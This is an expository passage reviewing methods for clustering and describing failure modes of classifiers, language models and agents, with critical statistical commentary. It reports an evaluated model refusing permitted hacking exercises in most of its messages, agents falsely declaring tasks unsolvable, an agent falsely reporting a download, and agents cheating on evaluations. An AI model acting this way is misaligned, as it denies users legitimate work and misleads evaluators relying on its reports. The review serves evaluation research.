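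DISEIL clusters failures using six numbers for each one, rather than language. The numbers are taken from the step where the policy first becomes unreliable. For a block-pushing task, they are the block's position (two numbers) and orientation (two), the progress through the episode, and the distance from the robot's arm to the block. The program tries two to six clusters and keeps the grouping with the best silhouette score, which is high when failures lie close to others in their own cluster and far from those in other clusters.

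Over 308 rounds on three tasks, the method chose three clusters 26.3% of the time, four 23.4%, five 21.4%, two 14.9% and six 14.0%. Khanal and colleagues state that although three was the most common choice, it is not the number of failure modes.

Some of the variation in the number of clusters may be real, because each round retrains the policy and may remove a failure mode. On one task, failures fell from 42 in the first round to 2 in the last. But the procedure also limits the number of clusters. A silhouette score requires at least two, so a round's failures would be split even if they all had the same cause. The procedure allows at most six clusters, so it can't separate more than six modes, and a round with four failures can have at most three clusters. Clustering random resamples of one round's failures would show how much the number varies when the policy stays the same.

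Clusters and causes don't match one to one either. A language model labelled the cause of each failure, and clusters averaged 1.35 to 1.86 different causes, depending on the task. Because these labels come from DISEIL itself, they measure its internal consistency more than its accuracy. The same caution applies to the robot taxonomies, where a language model chooses the number of categories. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that no single taxonomy is correct.

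Like the taxonomy method, DISEIL groups only failures. It does run a small test on new episodes, rejecting a proposed starting position if the current policy already succeeds from there. The share of proposals rejected this way would give a rough success rate for the described situation, but Khanal and colleagues treat the check as a design element and do not evaluate it.

### Whether targeted repairs reduced failures

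Both the taxonomy study and the DISEIL study used their groups to choose new training data. Gupta and colleagues collected 40,000 extra training samples for the indoor robot in places that matched its failure categories, such as those with featureless walls and thin objects. The failure rate fell from 46% to 18%, compared with 34% when the same amount of data was collected uniformly. The comparison doesn't show how much of the additional improvement came from using the categories rather than just collecting data near past crashes.

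DISEIL's experiments come closer to separating them. The table shows success rates from new starting positions after 20 demonstrations, for different methods of choosing each demonstration.

| Choice of demonstration | Grid navigation | Block pushing | Door opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random recorded failure | 89.1% | 82.3% | 80.0% |
| Failure with the highest loss | 89.1% | 92.0% | 81.8% |
| Strongest existing method | 89.1% | 94.1% | 84.2% |
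| DISEIL, with clustering | 91.3% | 96.1% | 88.6% |

Correcting the failure with the highest loss, without clustering, lowered success by an average of 4.4 points compared with DISEIL. However, this version also dropped the six-number description and the memory of earlier corrections, so clustering may not account for the whole difference. DISEIL beat the strongest existing method in nine of the ten combinations of task and input type and tied in the other, with an average lead of 2.8 points across the ten. On the three tasks in the table, its average lead was 9.1 points with only 10 demonstrations.

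The number of clusters also mattered, even though it isn't a count of failure modes. Fixing it in advance lowered scores by 4.1 to 7.4 points on average, about as much as removing clustering or more. The best fixed number was different for each task.

Neither study reports the failure rate within a described group before and after the repair. Extra training data could raise overall success without fixing the described problem, or it could move the failures elsewhere, as happened when Kang and colleagues retrained their BipedalWalker agent. To find out, a developer would need to run both the old and the retrained policy on new episodes that match the description.

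## Describing failure patterns in words with language models

Before 2022, most methods returned either a rule over recorded attributes or a group of examples that somebody had to interpret. Since then, researchers have used language models to write descriptions of the failures. These descriptions can include properties nobody recorded, such as "asks for a return date", and a program can check which new tasks fit them. But a language model can write a plausible description of almost any set of examples, so the results depend heavily on how the method checks its descriptions.

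### Propose and check

In *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*, Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-3 five texts from each of two groups and had it complete a sentence about how the groups differ. They repeated this with different texts to produce 60 candidate descriptions. A second model then checked each candidate on 400 random pairs of texts, one from each group, and the system returned the five that best distinguished the two groups.

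The test covered 54 datasets that people had already described. Without the check, at least one of the five descriptions came close to the human one in 7% of cases. The check raised this to 31%, training GPT-3 for the task raised it to 61%, and using a larger version of GPT-3 raised it to 76%.

Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*, developed this into a system called D5. The user also states a goal, such as finding out which questions a model gets wrong. To look for failure patterns, the developer makes the failed examples one group and the successful ones the other. D5 then works as follows:

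1. Split each group into two halves, one for exploration and one for validation.
2. Show a language model the goal and a few examples from the exploration half, and collect 60 candidate sentences.
3. Have another model judge which exploration examples fit each sentence.
4. Keep the sentences that fit significantly more failures than successes (p < 0.001).
5. Have people check the surviving sentences on the validation half.

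The score of a sentence is

V = (share of failures that fit) − (share of successes that fit)

In the invented web-agent log, "is a long task" fits 60% of the failures and 35% of the successes, so V is 25 points. "Takes place on a shop site with a date field" fits 15% of the failures and 2.5% of the successes, so V is 12.5 points, and D5 would rank the long tasks first. V equals the quality function (with a = 1) divided by p₀(1 − p₀). This divisor is the same for every sentence, so D5 ranks groups exactly as MIDOS does. D5 also avoids the selection effect because V takes successes into account.

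### How far to trust D5's sentences

Only step 5 uses held-out data, and it is expensive. Zhong and colleagues ran D5 on 675 problems and got 3,296 sentences, but people checked only 21 of them, at a cost of about $1,500. The researchers picked these 21 partly because they seemed likely to pass. Thirteen passed, with a target false discovery rate of 10%, but this is weak evidence about the other 3,275 sentences.

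The model that judges which examples fit is probably a bigger concern than chance alone. With 60 candidates for each of the two groups, D5 tested about 81,000 sentences, and at p < 0.001 about 81 would pass even if none described a real difference. But for the five discoveries that the paper presents in detail, the model's estimate of V was 1.4 to 3 times the human one. For example, D5 compared the texts that only one of two classifiers got right with those that only the other got right, and found that one set more often had an informal tone. The difference was 24 points according to the model and 8 according to people. Across all 13 discoveries, the rank correlation between the model's and the human estimates was 0.71.

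D5 scored low on a test of 300 problems with known answers. In each problem, the two groups of text differed in two ways. For example, one group was in English and mostly about sports, while the other was in French and mostly about art. If the goal was to compare topics, the right answer was "is sports-related". With GPT-4 as the proposer, D5 was right 27% of the time, compared with 8% without the check and 15% without the goal. The test is hard because the irrelevant difference separates the groups completely and so has the highest possible V. But if most of an agent's failures happen to come from one website, sentences about that website may similarly outscore the actual cause.

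D5 also describes the same pattern more than once. In airline reviews, for example, it reported complaints about rude staff twice, in slightly different words. Counting its sentences therefore overstates the number of patterns.

### Inventing the attributes first

HiBug2 uses language models at an earlier stage. Chen and colleagues showed GPT pairs of images from a dataset and had it list attributes that differed between them, covering the main object, the background and the whole image. GPT also suggested attributes likely to cause errors in the task, such as whether something hides part of the object. It then chose the possible values for each attribute and tagged every image.

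The result is a table like the ones that rule learners search. HiBug2 goes through the combinations from short to long and skips any with fewer than 10 images. It reports a slice when the model's performance there is more than 0.2 below its overall performance. With three attributes per slice, it reported 1,086 slices for one image classifier, 499 for a second and 384 for a third. For a model that estimates people's poses, it reported 11,357.

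This criterion doesn't account for chance. If a classifier is right 78% of the time on every kind of image, it will still get 5 or fewer right in about 5% of samples of 10 images, which is low enough for a slice to qualify. A search through 10,000 slices of 10 images would therefore report about 480 by chance. This may help explain why 64% of HiBug2's slices matched none of the known slices in the GH-ESD benchmark.

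One experiment avoids this problem because GPT saw none of the tested model's results before predicting which combinations of attributes would be difficult. Performance on those combinations was 18% to 27% below the overall level, depending on the task. So a language model can use general knowledge to find real weaknesses, though probably ones a developer would also expect.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether separate slices are separate bugs. They trained the classifier further on 20 images matching one slice, sitting white teddy bears.

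| Accuracy | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The repaired slice | 50.0% | 87.5% |
| Slices that share a tag with it | 84.0% | 86.2% |
| Slices that share no tag with it | 82.9% | 79.1% |

The slices that shared a tag improved as well, and the researchers conclude that slices with different tags can have the same underlying bug. This is plausible, but the evidence is one repair of one slice. After extra training on 20 teddy bears, the classifier may have predicted "teddy bear" more often, which would also raise accuracy on similar images and lower it on others. Either way, the 1,086 slices don't necessarily need 1,086 separate fixes.

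### Do known patterns exist, and can programs recover them?

In 2023, Hussein Mozannar and colleagues tried to help people use a language model better by teaching them where it fails, but the lessons did not make people more accurate at answering exam questions with the model's help. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori et al., 2025) investigates why. Possible reasons are that there were no patterns to teach, that the program described them badly, or that the study measured the wrong thing.

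To see whether failure patterns exist, they used labels that people had already given to the questions. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, labels questions by subject, and MathCAMPS labels each of 4,900 school mathematics problems with one of 49 curriculum standards. A label counted as a failure pattern if the model got at least a third of the questions with that label wrong.

On MathCAMPS, GPT-4o had one such pattern, which covered 11.2% of its errors, and GPT-3.5-turbo had five, which covered 37.6%. On the health part of MMLU, GPT-3.5-turbo had two, covering 36.7%. On the mathematics part, all five subjects qualified and covered every error.

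The last result shows a weakness of the fixed threshold. The five subjects can't all be worse than the average of the five, so they are not all failure regions within mathematics. The useful finding is only that GPT-3.5-turbo was bad at mathematics. The study also excluded as an outlier one MathCAMPS standard with 0% accuracy, which could have been the clearest failure pattern or the result of a faulty answer key.

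Next, Stringham and colleagues tested four ways of recovering these patterns automatically:

- The direct prompt gives GPT-4o all the wrongly answered questions and has it describe what they share.
- D5 compares the wrongly answered questions with the correctly answered ones, using GPT-4o both to propose sentences and to check them.
- IntegrAI, the method from the 2023 study, clusters embeddings and has a language model describe each cluster, then refine the description using similar questions from outside it.
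- Mapper graphs link overlapping clusters of embeddings and merge neighbouring ones that contain many errors, after which GPT-4o describes the result.

A language model scored how well the best description matched each known pattern, from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect). Its scores agreed closely with a human judge's. The table shows the averages.

| Model and questions | Known patterns | Direct prompt | D5 | IntegrAI | Mapper graphs |
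|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, MathCAMPS | 1 | 3.0 | 2.7 | 3.0 | – |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, MathCAMPS | 5 | 3.7 | 2.4 | 3.1 | 3.0 |
| Claude Sonnet, MathCAMPS | 7 | 2.9 | 3.3 | 3.0 | 3.6 |
| Claude Opus, MathCAMPS | 4 | 3.9 | 3.3 | 3.0 | 3.7 |
| Claude Haiku, MathCAMPS | 7 | 3.7 | 3.4 | 3.1 | 3.0 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, MMLU mathematics | 5 | 4.5 | 2.9 | 2.4 | 4.5 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, MMLU health | 2 | 3.5 | 2.8 | 2.7 | 1.7 |

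According to the researchers, a description that scores 4 is detailed enough to teach, while one that scores 3 often leaves out something important and may mislead. Only two of the 27 scores reach 4, both on MMLU mathematics. The direct prompt had the highest overall average, 3.6, and IntegrAI had the lowest, 2.9. These scores support the suspicion that poor descriptions held back the 2023 study.

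The comparison is less informative about D5. The score measures only recall, so describing false patterns doesn't lower it. The direct prompt never sees a correctly answered question, so it can list topics that are just as common among the successes. D5's check is meant to remove such sentences, but removing them can't raise its score here and may lower it. On MMLU mathematics, where every subject counts as a pattern, a method can score well just by naming the topics of the wrong answers. D5 looks for differences between wrong and right answers, and subject may not be one of them. The researchers also told D5 and IntegrAI how many patterns to return, a number a developer wouldn't know.

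Adding the model's step-by-step reasoning to the questions gave mixed results. Where it made results worse, the descriptions shifted towards general remarks about complexity or the number of steps. Giving a language model full agent transcripts will probably cause the same problem, since failed runs are often longer.

### Teaching people the patterns

In the third part of the study, Stringham and colleagues changed the measure of success to whether people could predict when the model would fail. They made this change because people may know that a model is likely to be wrong and still follow its answer when they can't answer the question themselves. Twenty participants, mostly doctoral students in language technology and their friends, saw 20 MMLU questions and decided for each whether they would use the model. They then learned descriptions of its strengths and weaknesses, taken from the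 2023 study, and went through the same questions again.

Eighteen of the 20 did better the second time (p = 0.0009), a large effect of 0.88 standard deviations. The average gain was 11 points for people with graduate training in computer science and 20 points for the others. But no control group answered the questions twice without the lesson, so practice may account for some of the gain. Part of the gain also came from questions that fit none of the descriptions, where the right response was "uncertain". Accuracy on these rose from 0% to 63%, but nobody could have identified them before the lesson.

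The results by subject show how a correct description can do harm:

| Subject | Before the lesson | After the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 13% | 87% |
| Elementary mathematics | 60% | 92% |
| Anatomy | 50% | 40% |
| High school statistics | 50% | 31% |
| Machine learning | 50% | 8% |
| Moral scenarios | 64% | 12% |

The descriptions did not mention the last four subjects, and participants apparently stretched other descriptions to fit them. One lesson was that the model does well on questions related to sociology. Participants seem to have applied it to moral scenarios, where their predictions of failure fell from 16 to 3. A description needs to be accurate about the cases it covers and clear about which cases those are, because readers will apply it to cases its writer never considered.

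### ProbeLLM

D5 and HiBug2 work with a fixed set of examples. ProbeLLM, which Huang and colleagues published in February 2026, writes new questions to find more failures. It starts from benchmark questions and repeats these steps:

1. Choose between a broad and a narrow search, then choose an earlier question to build on.
2. In a broad search, show a language model one typical question from each topic covered so far and have it write a question on a different topic. In a narrow search, have it change details of the chosen question, such as a name.
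3. Work out the correct answer, using web search or Python code where needed.
4. Put the question to the model under test and have a judge model compare its answer with the correct one.

Step 1 picks the option with the highest value of

failure rate of its follow-up questions + β √(ln N / n)

where n is the number of times the search has tried this option and N the number of times it has tried the one above it in the search tree. The second term is large for options that have had few tries, so the search doesn't stay with the first weakness it finds. The constant β sets how strongly it explores.

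When its search budget runs out, ProbeLLM clusters the failures it found into failure modes. It has a language model describe each error, embeds the question together with that description, and looks for dense groups. Failures outside any dense group stay unassigned. These made up 32% to 51% of all failures for the five models with published figures.

Restricting the search to questions with definite answers makes the labels more reliable than in many automated tests, though some are still wrong. Human reviewers agreed with the judge every time but found only 93.6% of the reference answers correct. At that rate, about 32 of DeepSeek-V3.2's 500 questions have a wrong reference answer. The model failed 209 questions, so if it answered those 32 correctly, about 15% of its recorded failures were correct answers. The share would be higher for a better model.

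### Do more clusters mean more kinds of failure?

Across 12 models, the number of clusters rose with the error rate (correlation 0.864). Huang and colleagues infer that models with higher error rates fail in more diverse ways, and that the cluster count reflects this diversity rather than an artefact.

But each model received the same number of questions, so a model with a higher error rate supplied more failures to cluster. More points tend to form more dense groups even if their variety is the same. Dividing the number of clusters by the number of failures gives a rough correction. The paper reports both error rates and cluster counts for eight OpenAI and Mistral models tested on four benchmarks, with 100 questions from each:

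| Model | Failures in 400 questions | Clusters | Clusters per 100 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 114 | 5 | 4.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 142 | 6 | 4.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 250 | 10 | 4.0 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 301 | 16 | 5.3 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 228 | 16 | 7.0 |
| Ministral-8B | 297 | 19 | 6.4 |
| Mistral-7B (2024) | 310 | 20 | 6.5 |
| Mistral-7B (2023) | 322 | 16 | 5.0 |

Across these eight models, the number of failures has a correlation of 0.90 with the number of clusters. Its correlation with the number of clusters per 100 failures is 0.47, which could easily be chance with so few models. GPT-4o-mini failed more than twice as often as GPT-5.2 but had slightly fewer clusters per failure. The 0.90 correlation is therefore roughly what the number of failures alone would produce, and it doesn't show that weaker models fail in more varied ways.

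The cluster count may still be informative. Ministral-3-8B had more clusters than GPT-4o-mini (16 versus 10) despite having fewer failures (228 versus 250). A fairer test would draw the same number of failures from every model, say 114, many times and cluster each sample.

Huang and colleagues have better evidence when they compare ProbeLLM with ordinary benchmarks. For Llama 3.1 8B, about 240 clustered failures from the benchmarks formed 4 clusters, while about the same number from ProbeLLM formed 19. The number of failures can't explain that difference, but ProbeLLM's narrow search might, because it writes variants of a single question. A dozen such variants lie close together in the embedding and look like a cluster, so some of the 19 may be families of near-copies.

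The clusters also depend on the clustering program's settings. The researchers varied two of these settings and looked at pairs of failures that shared a cluster under at least one combination. On average, such pairs shared a cluster under 55% to 82% of the combinations, depending on the model. The paper calls this consistently high, but at the lower end the program separated the pair, or left one of them unassigned, under almost half of the combinations.

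The paper also proves that the narrow search identifies a failure mode with probability at least 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the lowest failure rate near the first failure and n is the number of variants tried. The proof assumes that failures cluster, and it counts a single further failure as confirmation. If a model failed at random on 20% of all questions, ten variants would "confirm" a failure mode 89% of the time, even though none existed. A useful test would compare the variants' failure rate with the model's failure rate on other questions.

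### Adding and removing the suspected cause

*TRUE* (Yang, 2026) changes the questions themselves rather than only comparing groups. A language model compares wrong solutions with reference solutions and writes candidate failure modes as yes/no conditions. The program then adds a condition to questions the tested model answered correctly, removes it from questions that model got wrong, and measures how the results change. Shapley values divide the effect among five conditions at a time. On one set of basic mathematics problems, calculating areas had the largest effect.

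This is stronger evidence of a cause than a difference between failures and successes, if the change affects only the condition being tested. Changing only that condition is easier for "requires calculating an area" than for "overlooks constraints", another of the modes, because the latter describes what the model did and can't be written into a question.

Yang also repeated the analysis on random subsamples of 5 to 40 questions. The lists of five modes typically had about four in common, but their order was much less stable, with rank correlations between 0 and 0.71. A developer could reasonably use such a list to decide what to investigate, but not what to fix first.

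## Sorting the failures of language-model agents from their transcripts

A language model can check a wrong answer to a mathematics problem in one reading. But an agent's transcript may record hundreds of steps, so a program that sorts failures by cause must first find the step that caused each failure.

The most obvious difficulty is that transcripts are long. A single one can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens (word fragments), according to Transluce, a research organisation that builds tools for reading transcripts. For *AgentRx*, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) spent 62.5 hours annotating 170 failed runs by hand.

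An early mistake also produces later symptoms. Barke and colleagues marked 295 errors in 44 failed runs of Magentic-One, a team of agents that browse the web and handle files. In one run, the coordinating agent wrongly reported downloading a PDF, then based its plan on that file. Much later, at step 51, a content filter blocked the agent. The study's diagnostic program identified the filter as the cause of the failure.

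Sometimes the fault lies outside the agent. The published percentages imply that 45 of the 170 runs failed mainly because the request lacked information, no tool existed for it, a restriction blocked the agent, or a system was unreachable. These causes accounted for 16 of 39 failures in simulated customer-service tasks from the benchmark τ-bench. Some of these cases are arguably the agent's fault, since an agent can often ask for missing information.

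### MAST, a hand-built list of failure modes

Many later studies sort failures with MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, which Mert Cemri and colleagues published in 2025. They collected 200 transcripts, averaging more than 15,000 lines each, from seven open-source systems in which several agents cooperate. Six experts read them using grounded theory, a method from the social sciences. Readers start without categories, write a note on each problem they see, and build categories by comparing and merging the notes. The result was 14 failure modes in three groups:

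| Group | Examples of modes |
|---|---|
| System design | Disobeying the task specification, repeating steps, losing the conversation history |
| Misalignment between agents | Ignoring another agent's input, failing to ask for clarification |
| Task verification | Stopping too early, verifying a result incorrectly |

Three annotators independently labelled 15 of the transcripts and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

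κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A high kappa means annotators apply the definitions the same way. It doesn't show that the 14 modes are the right ones, because annotators would also agree almost perfectly if they sorted transcripts by length.

A language model labels transcripts in bulk by reading each one alongside the definitions and marking which modes occur. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026), which uses MAST to study agents that consult stronger models, cites the original validation of this procedure, in which the model matched the experts with 94% accuracy and a kappa of 0.77. These figures imply a chance agreement of about 74%, which is high because most modes are absent from most transcripts. If the model and the experts mark modes equally often, about one in five of the model's marks is wrong. Under the same assumption, a model that never marked anything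 would be about 85% accurate.

The choice of judge also matters. When *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for multi-agent systems, gave three additional judge models the same final responses and reference answers, the judges disagreed about the detailed causes of failure.

### Locating the decisive step

MAST labels describe a whole run, so a developer can't tell from them where the run went wrong. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines the decisive error as the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Its dataset, Who&When, contains 184 failed runs from 127 systems. Annotation took about 84 hours, and the annotators were uncertain about 15% to 30% of their labels.

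The best automated accuracy was 53.5% for naming the responsible agent and 14.2% for naming the exact step. On the longest logs, step accuracy was close to zero. Zhang and colleagues found the methods more reliable for overall statistics than for individual runs, which helps a developer who only wants to know which agent fails most often. But averaging over many runs does not remove systematic errors.

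AgentRx, the program that Barke and colleagues built, gives the judge more evidence:

1. Convert the log to a standard format.
2. Write checks based on the tool descriptions, any written policy and the run so far.
3. Apply the checks to each step and record every violation with its evidence.
4. Have a judge model read the transcript, the violations and a checklist of nine failure categories, then name the first error from which the agent never recovered.

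For example, an agent may look up a product and report that 11 T-shirt options are available. AgentRx writes a check that counts the options in the tool's output.

Barke and colleagues report that AgentRx located the critical step 75% more accurately, on average, than the method from Who&When. Comparing AgentRx with a plain judge that reads the same transcript without the extra evidence is a more demanding test. The table shows how often each version named the exact step.

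| Source of failed runs | Median steps | Plain judge | AgentRx, one setting throughout | AgentRx, best setting per source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench | 36 | 29.9% | 39.3% | 42.7% |
| Flash (cloud incidents) | 3 | 80.2% | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| Magentic-One | 33 | 32.6% | 35.6% | 36.4% |
| Sample from MAST and Who&When | 10 | 51.9% | 61.5% | 61.5% |

Using one setting throughout adds between zero and about 10 points. A developer wouldn't know the best setting for a new agent in advance, so that column is somewhat optimistic. Short runs also contribute much to the high scores on Flash, since picking one of three steps at random would be right a third of the time.

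With its best settings, AgentRx assigned the right category to 46% to 66% of failures, depending on the source. Always choosing the most common category would be right about 33% of the time. On τ-bench, underspecified requests caused 13 of the 39 failures, more than any other category, but the judge identified none of them in either of the two settings with results broken down by category. These errors don't cancel out over many runs, so a developer who counted the labels would look for faults in the agent even though a third of the failures came from the requests.

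### Behavioural abstractions

*Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, September 2026) presents AgentScope, a program that simplifies the transcript before diagnosing it. AgentScope turns each run into a graph. Each node summarises the purpose, action and result of one step, and the links show which steps depend on which. The program then checks the graph against "neural invariants", rules whose conditions a language model evaluates. One rule requires each action to match the purpose stated in the step before it. AgentScope keeps every violation as a candidate, then selects the one that best explains the failure.

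The table compares AgentScope with a simpler method in which a language model reads the transcript one step at a time. The figures show how often each method found the exact step when it had access to the correct solution to the task.

| Test and method | GPT-4o | GPT-5.1 | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, generated systems: step by step | 23.0% | 26.2% | 36.5% |
| Who&When, generated systems: AgentScope | 31.8% | 25.4% | 38.1% |
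| Who&When, hand-built systems: step by step | 15.5% | 20.7% | 17.2% |
| Who&When, hand-built systems: AgentScope | 25.9% | 22.4% | 24.1% |
| AgentErrata: step by step | 10.6% | 1.7% | 17.8% |
| AgentErrata: AgentScope | 28.4% | 29.7% | 33.3% |

With GPT-5.1, the two methods differ by one run on each part of Who&When. AgentScope's large lead is on AgentErrata, which Bi and colleagues made by injecting faults into 303 successful runs. They chose the faults from the same ten types that AgentScope's rules check for, which favours their method. Planted errors can also be easier to recognise than natural ones, so Who&When is probably the better guide. None of these studies used a model released after 2025. Current models may do better, although GPT-5.1 did not consistently beat the older GPT-4o.

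### What counts as the decisive step

Some measured errors are disagreements about definitions. Bi and colleagues found that Who&When generally marks the first mistake, while AgentScope picks the one with the greatest effect on the outcome. Many GPT-5.1 answers counted as wrong were later steps in the same chain of errors. Barke and colleagues, who look for the first unrecoverable error, describe a Who&When run in which the agent recovered from the marked mistake by switching tools, then failed later because it invented a file path.

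The definition affects how failures are grouped. Suppose the invented web agent types a return date into the wrong box at step 4, accepts results for the wrong week at step 9, and places the order at step 15. A method that looks for the first mistake puts this run under date entry. A method that looks for the last chance to recover puts it under verification, along with many failures that have nothing to do with dates. The 30 date-field failures could form a clear group or be scattered through a much larger one, even if both methods read every transcript correctly.

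### Open-ended clustering in Docent

A fixed list can't reveal a failure mode that nobody has put on it. Docent, Transluce's program for analysing transcripts, lets the categories come from the runs. Transluce describes a typical analysis as a series of queries and readings:

1. A database query selects the runs, such as all failures of one model.
2. A language model reads each transcript separately and answers a question about it, such as whether the agent tried to open files that don't exist, and why.
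3. A single call to the model receives all these short answers and groups them by cause.
4. The names of the groups can become the answer options for another reading, which assigns each transcript to a group.
5. Further readings divide large groups until each one suggests a specific repair.

For 100 runs, step 2 takes 100 calls and step 3 takes one. This lets the program compare far more text than would fit in one prompt, but the grouping depends on what was recorded in the first reading. If the question was about missing files and the summaries leave out dates, no later step that works from those summaries can find the date-field failures.

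In Docent, the wording of the prompts replaces the distance and density settings of ordinary clustering algorithms, and the model determines the number of groups. A developer could test the groups' stability by repeating step 3 with the answers in a different order and keeping the groups that reappear, but a stable group can still be attributed to the wrong cause.

Docent records which runs each claim came from, so a developer can check the claim against them. Transluce warns that a step can cite only what was in its prompt. A claim based on summaries may therefore cite the summaries, and the developer has to trace it back to the transcripts.

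### Refusals in the UK AI Security Institute's transcripts

The UK AI Security Institute's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* covers 6,390 runs. Nine anonymised models each made 10 attempts at each of 71 hacking exercises, where the agent must find a hidden string of text. The researchers read a sample of failed transcripts from ten exercises, noted anything suspicious, and measured how common it was.

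One model did not really try to solve many of the exercises. In about 30% of its transcripts, each around 800 messages long, 95% of the model's messages were variations on a refusal. It mostly entered these refusals through the answer-submission tool, which it called 60,000 times in 710 attempts. In the pass rate, all these runs had counted as failures to solve the exercise. Another model triggered its provider's usage-policy warning in 31% of transcripts.

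Three other models tended to give up. In 20% to 60% of their messages, depending on the model and the type of statement, they said the task was unsolvable, asked for more information or gave the user instructions. The AI Security Institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* reports that two agents called tools in fewer than half of their turns, although they were told to call one every turn. Giving up may be a symptom of failure rather than its cause, since the long messages associated with it became more common as the runs went on.

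The searches used a list of statements fixed in advance, and the scanning model was given one message at a time, without the tools' outputs. The researchers only spot-checked the model's accuracy. They scanned 90 failed transcripts for about £300, so scanning all 6,390 at the same rate would cost about £21,000. Many successful runs are shorter, which would reduce the cost.

### When the environment is broken

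Transluce used Docent on InterCode, another set of hacking exercises, and found that the agent was trying to use software packages missing from its environment. Installing them raised GPT-4o's success rate from 68.6% to 78%, which removed about three in ten failures. This is better evidence than a cluster description alone because the developers changed the suspected cause and reran the agent.

Before the repair, tasks that needed those packages could have formed a real failure region, but like a region created by a faulty checker, it would have revealed little about GPT-4o's hacking ability.

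In a second, less clear-cut case, GPT-5.1 Codex scored 6.5 points below its predecessor, GPT-5 Codex, on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line tasks. Transluce's summary on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* page attributes the drop to time-outs rather than performance, because 49% of the newer model's runs timed out, against 29% of the older one's. But time-outs rose by 20 points, much more than the score fell, so many of the extra time-outs may have been on runs that would have failed anyway, or the newer model may have done better when it finished. A developer who needs quick results might also count slowness as a fault of the agent.

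Success labels can be wrong too. The US standards agency NIST searched the transcripts of agent evaluations for cases where the agent succeeded by cheating, such as by finding the solution online. People confirmed each reported case, though NIST warns that its search may have missed others. A method that is applied only to failed runs would miss these cases, and a region where the agent usually cheats could look like a strength.

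### Sixty categories, six groups

By 2026 there were many competing lists of failure types. In July, *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) collected more than sixty named categories from 27 papers and merged them into six groups: tool errors, planning errors, deterioration over long runs, poor coordination between agents, safety and security failures, and invalid measurements.

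They merged categories that seemed to concern the same stage of an agent's work. For example, they counted both invented function names and wrong numbers of function calls as errors in identifying tools. This grouping makes sense for a survey, but the two errors may need different fixes. An automatic check of function names would catch only the invented names.

Albayaydh and colleagues argue that the six groups are credible because several research teams independently arrived at similar distinctions. But they built the groups from those teams' categories, so some resemblance was inevitable. The match is also looser than they suggest. They link MAST's categories to their groups for coordination and invalid measurements, but MAST's verification failures occur when agents don't check their own work, while the measurement group covers faulty benchmarks. They acknowledge that another team might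 draw the boundaries differently.

Taxonomies disagree partly because the agents they describe differ. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies agents that represent different people and keep their information private. Three MAST failure modes, including the loss of a shared conversation history, don't occur in these systems, but new ones do, such as failing to discover what another agent can do. When Barke and colleagues ran AgentRx on 1,022 MAST transcripts, 7.6% received a label with no counterpart in MAST.

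Other disagreements arise because some researchers divide the same errors more finely than others, and more data won't settle those. So no taxonomy can serve as the complete list needed to count false and missed discoveries, and even a category that matches one in MAST may be too broad to guide a repair. It is better to test whether the category predicts something, such as which failures a particular repair will remove. ProbeAgent tests a related prediction, that the error will recur on new tasks.

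### Which methods read successful runs

Most of these methods explain failures without checking whether the same behaviour is common in successful runs:

| Method | Use of successful runs |
|---|---|
| MAST, as used in *Ask Your Advisor* | None |
| Who&When and AgentRx | None |
| AgentScope | Raw material for planted faults |
| Docent | Optional comparison with failures on the same task |
| AI Security Institute | Scans of ten solved and ten unsolved tasks |

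The Institute's comparison can mislead because the solved and unsolved tasks are different. Harder tasks may cause both failure and giving up, even if giving up doesn't affect the result. Docent avoids this problem by comparing runs on the same task, and its example instructions also include checking whether avoiding the error was important to the successful runs. The Institute had ten attempts by each model at each task, so it could make the same comparison wherever some attempts succeeded and others failed.

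*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (Jha, Arora et al., 2026) applied MAST to both failed and successful runs of agents that diagnose faults in computer systems. The first two columns show how often the runs contained "incorrect verification". The last column is a calculation that assumes each agent failed half of its runs.

| Agent | Failed runs with the mode | Successful runs with the mode | Failure rate when the mode occurs |
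|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 66% | 14% | 82% |
| Second model | 83% | 43% | 66% |
| Third model | 94% | 50% | 65% |

The mode is a stronger sign of failure in the first model than in the third, where it appears in nearly every failed run but also in half of the successful ones. A developer who read only the failures would miss this and worry most about the third model.

Some of the link between incorrect verification and failure may come from the definition. If an agent declares a wrong answer finished, its check was almost certainly missing or faulty. A judge that can tell the run failed may also be more likely to label the check incorrect. Hiding the outcome from the judge would reduce this bias but not the overlap in definition.

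Even a strong link would not define a failure region, because verification happens during the run. The developer would still need to find a property of the task that makes verification hard, such as having no test the agent can run.

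## Testing whether a suspected failure mode recurs on new tasks

An explanation of a failure drawn from one transcript may describe a recurring problem with the agent or something that happened only in that run. ProbeAgent, Huang and colleagues' successor to ProbeLLM, tries to distinguish the two by writing new tasks that contain the suspected cause and running the same agent on them. For about half of the explanations it tested properly, the failure did not recur at all.

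### From one failure to sibling tasks

Suppose an agent has to compute a total and save it in a report, but it stops without saving anything. ProbeAgent handles such a failure as follows:

1. Before the run, a language model turns a benchmark task that the agent has already failed into a new test, with its own environment, instructions, checking program and reference solution.
2. The agent attempts the test, and the checker finds no report.
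3. A language model reads the transcript and records the omitted action (saving), the point where it should have happened (after the computation), the trigger (the task requires a file) and the correction (write the file).
4. The program writes "sibling" tasks that keep the trigger but change the subject, data, tools or output format. For example, the analysis of a CSV file may become a database query whose result belongs in a JSON file.
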